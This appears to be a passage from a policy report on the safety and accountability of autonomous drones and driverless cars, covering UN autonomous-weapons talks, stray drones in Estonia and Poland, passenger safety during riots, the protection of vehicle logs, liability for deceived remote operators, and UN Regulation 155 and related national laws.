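No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The states agreed to work on an "instrument" for two more years but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol.

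Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. One proposal, from seven countries including Brazil and Austria, would have opened formal negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

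Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine faces the pressures towards autonomy as directly as any country, so its position is evidence that a state under heavy jamming can accept limits, though much depends on what they cover. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. An interceptor that attacks only drones might well remain legal under such a treaty. Until at least 2028, the general law of war will have to govern what a weapon does after losing its link.

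### Drones that come down in the wrong country

An unsupervised drone can also harm people far from its intended target. On 25 August 2025, the remains of a drone turned up in a field in Tartu County, Estonia. Estonian officials said it was probably a Ukrainian drone bound for a target in Russia, and that Russian interference with satellite navigation had probably pushed it off course. It hurt nobody, but the people living nearby, who had no part in the war, had received no warning.

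Around twenty Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. The Polish government called this deliberate, while Belarus said electronic warfare had made drones lose their way. A stray drone may follow much the same track as one sent deliberately, so governments may have to decide how to respond before they know the cause. Responding is also dangerous. Polish media later reported that a missile fired at the drones by a Polish fighter jet had damaged a house in the village of Wyryki.

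Operators can reduce this risk before take-off by allowing for navigation error that builds up unnoticed. A false drift of one metre a second adds up to 10.8 kilometres over a three-hour flight, so a planned ten-kilometre distance from a border would not be enough. A faster drift needs a wider margin or an independent check on position.

The drone also needs a cautious rule for disagreements between its navigation systems. If the satellite receiver puts it 15 kilometres inside the permitted area and the inertial system puts it on the boundary, it should act on whichever position is less likely to lead to harm. An armed drone in that state should disarm if its design allows, since its position data is no longer reliable.

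### Passengers in a car that cannot leave

A driverless car usually falls back on stopping, which works only if the surroundings are safe enough to stop in. Passengers caught in a riot may need the car to keep moving, but it cannot drive through a crowd. On 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company suspended service in part of the city. Late that year, a Waymo car drove through the scene of a police standoff in downtown Los Angeles, past a suspect lying on the ground. Stopping promptly would have left the car beside the danger.

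A remote assistant who can't steer the car can still help here. They can see that the people around the car are hostile and not just crossing the road, speak to the passengers, call the police and keep other cars away. The passengers know things the assistant doesn't, such as whether someone is trying to open a door, so the assistant should ask them before suggesting that they stay or get out. A passenger's call for help should take priority over routine requests from the fleet.

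All of that stops if someone jams the link. The doors therefore have to open from the inside without a command from the company, and passengers need simple instructions already stored in the car. They should also be able to ask the car to move on when the road is clear, with its own safety checks still active.

Keeping cars away from violence in the first place is more reliable. Since 1 July 2026, California law has let emergency officials send companies an electronic notice to clear an area, and the companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. The notice needs strong authentication, because a forged one could empty a district of cars or send them all down the same street. Companies cannot reach a car that has already lost its link, so they should send the instruction to cars approaching the area as well as those inside.

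### What a captured vehicle gives away

A captured vehicle can endanger people far away. Its logs may show where it took off, which in a war can lead an enemy to the operators. Its stored login details may also give access to other vehicles, unless each vehicle has its own keys and the company cancels a missing vehicle's keys immediately.

Autonomous cars also record the people around them. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published footage from a Waymo car to help find a hit-and-run driver. A thief or a hostile government could use similar footage to learn who attended a protest or visited a clinic.

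Deleting everything at the first sign of capture would protect these people, but it could destroy evidence of how an attack happened and would give a company an easy explanation for missing records. It would be better for the vehicle to encrypt its logs with a public key and for the company to keep the private key at its office. Someone who seized the vehicle could not read the logs, but investigators could still use them if they recovered the storage or if a copy had reached the office earlier. The vehicle should not keep video that nobody needs.

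### Who answers for a deceived operator

Suppose an intruder alters the video and the operator guides a car into an oncoming van. The intruder is the most obviously guilty person, but police may never find them. The others who could be held responsible are the operator, the company that runs the service and the companies that built the car and the control station.

When an attack leads to harm, the operator is the easiest person to identify and often the least able to have prevented it. One precedent is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. There was evidence that the driver had been looking away from the road, whereas a deceived operator may have been watching closely.

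Anyone judging fairly whether an operator was negligent has to consider what a careful person would have noticed with the same screen and the same time. In the 2018 position-check experiment, people who were shown a warning still missed 22% of real attacks, so missing one does not prove carelessness. Dismissing a specific warning without looking, or approving a path while the display showed that the video was out of date, would be stronger evidence of carelessness.

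Responsibility for harm should also depend on who had the power to prevent it. A company that gives one person 40 vehicles and ten seconds for each decision has chosen to accept some mistakes. If it then blames the operator for each one, operators will learn to hide their doubts, and other staff will hear about attacks later than they should.

Victims can receive compensation under civil law before anyone establishes who was careless. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself compensates the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for the harm it does. If someone uses the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead, but the keeper also remains liable if the keeper's own fault made the misuse possible.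 Applied to hijacking, this rule gives keepers a reason to secure their cars.

Manufacturers will find it harder to blame the attacker under a new European Union directive on product liability, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider safety-related cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective. If a defect and an outsider's act together cause damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The victim still has to prove the defect, but the directive's rules on disclosing evidence give some help.

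Responsibility is harder to assign in war, because compensation is less certain and the main question is often criminal guilt. The law of war judges commanders and operators on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An operator who honestly and reasonably believed false information may have committed no crime, even if civilians died. The accountability gap that critics fear in autonomous weapons can therefore arise even with a person fully in the loop. The Cipher Brief sensibly concludes from the war in Ukraine that accountability cannot rest on an operator's final click and has to cover the people who designed the process leading up to it.

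### UN Regulation 155 and the rules for remote staff

The most important international rule on car cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it. The EU has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024. It does not cover drones or boats, or bind cars sold only in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles under a different system.

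A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and then approval for each type of vehicle. It has to assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. After vehicles are sold, it must monitor for attacks, respond to them and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The vehicle must also provide data that investigators can use to analyse an attack.

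The regulation's list of threats covers much of what an operator faces, including false satellite navigation messages, attacks on the servers that support vehicles, and floods of data that block a service. It also covers attackers tricking an innocent person, such as an operator, into enabling an attack. The remedies listed for this last threat are giving each person only the access they need, defining security procedures, and logging what people do.

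Those measures would limit what a deceived operator can do, but they do not help the operator notice the deception. The regulation sets no limit on vehicles per person, no minimum time for a decision and no test of whether staff can recognise an attack. A manufacturer could comply and still leave one tired assistant to handle requests from fifty cars. The assistant may also work for a company other than the manufacturer.

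Germany links the vehicle's security more closely to the person who supervises it. Its law on driverless vehicles requires each one to have a technical supervisor, who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk state if the radio link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it. A manufacturer that discovers tampering must inform the authorities at once. A separate German regulation has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial period.

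Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that run cars with nobody aboard in charge, though the government does not plan to bring the full system into force until 2027. American rules for remote staff still vary by state, and the Senate's questions to Waymo focused on where the staff work and what licences they hold. Published results from unannounced exercises would be better evidence than a driving licence of whether staff can recognise an attack.
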